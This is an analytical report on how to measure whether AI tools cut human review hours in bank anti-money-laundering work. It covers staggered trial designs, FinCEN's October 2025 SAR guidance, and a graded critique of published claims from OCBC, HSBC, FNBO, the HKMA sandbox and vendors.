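In the third quarter, hours per 1,000 alerts fell by 130 in Group 2, which had just started using the tool, and by 40 in Group 3, which did not have it yet. So the tool accounts for about 90 hours of the drop in Group 2, and the shorter records for 40. Comparing the first quarter with the last would wrongly attribute all 130 hours to the tool. By the fourth quarter every group has the tool, and the bank can no longer separate its effect from that of later changes. The bank might therefore keep one group without the tool for longer.

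The effect can also change as people get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes after repeated use. Reviewers may learn when to trust the tool, start accepting everything, or grow tired of its warnings and ignore them.

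Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomly assigning some reviewers to use the tool throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop using it at different times. Comparing long-standing users with new ones shows the effect of habit. Comparing reviewers who have just lost the tool with those who never had it shows whether using it has weakened reviewers' own skills. The paper is about the quality of decisions, but a bank can use the same design to measure review hours.

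The design also avoids a weakness of experiments that show reviewers the tool on some cases and hide it on others. Reviewers carry habits from the assisted cases into the unassisted ones, and Wang and Baiocchi show that this can bias the estimated effect. The hidden-output test has the same weakness if a firm uses it to estimate what would happen over the long term without the model.

A test with five time periods needs at least ten reviewers to fill all the schedules, and many more for a precise result. A small bank can learn more from a simpler trial in which half its reviewers have the tool and half do not. The method also assumes that reviewers don't influence each other and that the algorithm stays the same. Banks should therefore assign schedules to whole teams rather than to individuals who sit near each other, and avoid updating the algorithm during the test.

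### FinCEN's October 2025 answers

A bank could realistically mistake shorter records for an effect of AI. On 9 October 2025, FinCEN and four federal banking regulators answered four questions about SARs, and three of the answers could reduce reviewers' work.

In the past, FinCEN encouraged banks to document their decisions not to file, but it never required them to. If a bank still wants a record, a short statement will usually be enough.

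After filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), banks can also skip the separate review for continuing activity and rely on their ordinary monitoring, if it is reasonably designed to find such activity. The separate review grew out of FinCEN's suggestion in 2000 that banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days. Banks that still follow the 90-day cycle normally file the second report within 150 days of first detecting the activity.

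Under the third answer, a cash transaction's closeness to the $10,000 reporting threshold doesn't by itself require a SAR if the bank has no reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid a report. If a bank responds by switching off some simple alerts for such transactions, its reviewers will get fewer easy cases, and its average review time will rise as it did when the model closed easy cases.

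The savings from shorter documentation could be larger than those from AI. Suppose 1,200 of the example bank's 2,000 hard alerts end without a SAR, and analysts now spend five minutes recording the reason instead of the 25 that FinCEN estimates for this task. That saves 400 hours a quarter, twice what the new tool saves on hard alerts. Together, the changes cut the average hard alert from 60 minutes to 42. A bank that overlooked its new documentation policy would credit AI with all 18 minutes saved, when AI accounts for only six.

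If the bank also stops 400 separate reviews of continuing activity, at 45 minutes each, it saves another 300 hours. It should report documentation and these reviews on separate lines so that it can compare the quarters with and without them.

The relevant date for measuring the effect of the answers is when each bank changed its own procedures. Comparing all banks before and after 9 October would not isolate that effect, because the answers changed no legal requirement and each bank can respond when it likes. KPMG's *FinCEN* (2025) pointed out that the examiners' manual did not yet reflect the answers, and advised banks to make changes step by step after consulting auditors and supervisors.

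Other rules can also change the amount or difficulty of the work. FinCEN (2026) has proposed letting firms move resources to higher-risk areas, which could leave analysts with fewer but harder cases. Morrison Foerster describes an order that requires money services businesses near the southwest border to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. FinCEN dropped the counties in California and Arizona when it reissued the order in September 2026, so businesses there have fewer reports to file, whatever software they use.

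### What banks, regulators and vendors have published

The most detailed recent result is from OCBC, a bank in Singapore. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A language model explains each alert to the analysts. In a month of live use with three analysts, the bank had 302 alerts, up from 211 a month under its old rules. The share that analysts confirmed rose from 61% to 89%.

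These figures imply that confirmed cases rose from about 129 to 269, while false alarms fell from about 82 to 33. This looks like a much better use of the analysts' time, but it doesn't show that they work less. With 43% more alerts, time per alert would have to fall by 30% to keep total hours steady, and the paper gives no review times. Elsewhere it says the analysts reviewed 100 cases a week for four weeks, which doesn't match 302 alerts in a month.

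OCBC also sets the size of the queue to match what its analysts can investigate, which is about 100 of the 20,000 to 30,000 cases the model scores each week. A better model changes which 100 they see, but their hours may stay the same. Some of the increase in the confirmation rate could be automation bias, because analysts read the model's explanation before deciding.

The most quoted result comes from HSBC, which developed its monitoring system with Google. HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* reports 60% fewer false-positive cases and two to four times as much financial crime found. Google Cloud, the vendor, instead reports a 60% reduction in all alerts, which is a different claim. If 9,500 of 10,000 alerts are false, cutting false alerts by 60% and doubling genuine ones leaves 4,800 alerts, a reduction of 52%.

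The HKMA's report includes a case study of an unnamed global bank that built a "Dynamic Risk Assessment" system with a cloud provider. Rowena (2026), in *4 Ways Hong Kong Banks Fight Financial Crime Using AI*, gives the results as 60% fewer false positives, two to four times as much suspicious activity detected, and investigations about 50% faster. Celent's *HSBC* (2023) uses the same name for HSBC's system, so the case study is probably about HSBC again and not independent confirmation.

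Even these results do not show whether HSBC's analysts have less work. Suppose that before the change there were 9,500 false alerts taking 20 minutes each and 500 genuine cases taking five hours each, and that investigating a genuine case now takes half as long. Total hours would fall by about a third if the bank found twice as many genuine cases, but rise by 11% if it found four times as many. "50% faster" might also mean that an investigation takes only a third less time. In *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O’Donogue, 2025), an HSBC executive said the bank was finding more than twice as many SARs and doing it "four times faster", a figure that may refer to a different part of the process.

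Another Hong Kong case study suggests that the work can increase. A large bank's new model gave a high-risk rating to many business customers whom the old one had rated medium. For every 100 of these customers, the bank escalated 70 for investigation. The investigations may be worthwhile, since the bank eventually closed the accounts of 40%, but each one takes staff time.

Several other figures cover only one step. FNBO, an Omaha bank, says AI agents halve the time needed to research alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). In the HKMA's sandbox, where banks test generative AI under supervision, the time to prepare a suspicious transaction report fell by 30% to 80%, according to The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*. If preparing reports accounts for 7% of the cost of the whole process, as at the US banks the Government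 Accountability Office studied, that reduction would save only about 2% to 6% of the total.

The vendor WorkFusion makes a larger claim about adverse media, news reports that link a customer to crime. RegTech Analyst's *How AI agents are cutting costs in AML operations* repeats WorkFusion's figures that an analyst takes 10 to 20 minutes to assess each search result, while the software takes two or three. The software's figure is only its running time and leaves out the time a person still spends on the final review.

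*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) estimates that reviewing about 255 alerts a day would take 12 to 14 analysts. This is a projection that assumes 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift.

None of the results in the table has a high grade, which would require a randomised or staggered comparison that recorded total hours and the detection rate.

| Result | Design | Grade as evidence about workload |
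|---|---|---|
| OCBC's mule-account model | One month compared with the old rules; no control group or review hours | Low to medium |
| HSBC's monitoring system, including the likely HKMA case study | Bank's statements and a regulator's case study; no method given | Low |
| Large Hong Kong bank's customer ratings | Regulator's case study; no review hours | Low |
| HKMA sandbox trials | Regulator's summary of trials; one step only | Low |
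| FNBO's research agents | Bank's own statement; one step only | Low |
| WorkFusion's adverse-media agent | **Vendor figure**; leaves out the final human review | Very low |
| Rwandan mobile money | Projection from assumed review times | Not a measurement |

All of these results concern financial crime. The sandbox also tested AI-written credit assessments, and more than 70% were considered valuable references, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republished an article on the trials. That figure measures usefulness, and the underwriters may have spent as long as before on each loan. None of the results measures how AI changes the hours people spend on underwriting or insurance claims, so the savings on alerts may not carry over to that work.

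### No public trend in review hours

None of these publications tracks review hours over several years, so they do not show whether human review work is rising or falling across banking or insurance. A firm may know its own trend, but outsiders mostly see counts of reports.

Butler explains in *More SARs, not better ones* that the US count for 2025, about 4.1 million SARs, covers only original reports. It excludes reports on continuing activity, which make up roughly 15% of all filings and would bring the total to around 4.8 million. Their exclusion may explain why the 2025 count looks lower than FinCEN's for 2022.

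It also means the published count can't show whether banks have stopped filing continuing reports since FinCEN's October 2025 answers. Jim Richards, a former head of anti-money-laundering work at Wells Fargo, makes this point in Butler's article and predicts that AI agents will lead to more SARs, "not necessarily better and fewer". If Richards is right, each report could take less time while total hours keep rising.

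A national average of hours per SAR would mostly reflect a few very large banks. According to Butler, using 2019 data, the four largest filers submit more SARs in a day than 80% of other banks do in ten years. If those four automated most of their reviews, the average could fall sharply while thousands of community banks worked as before.
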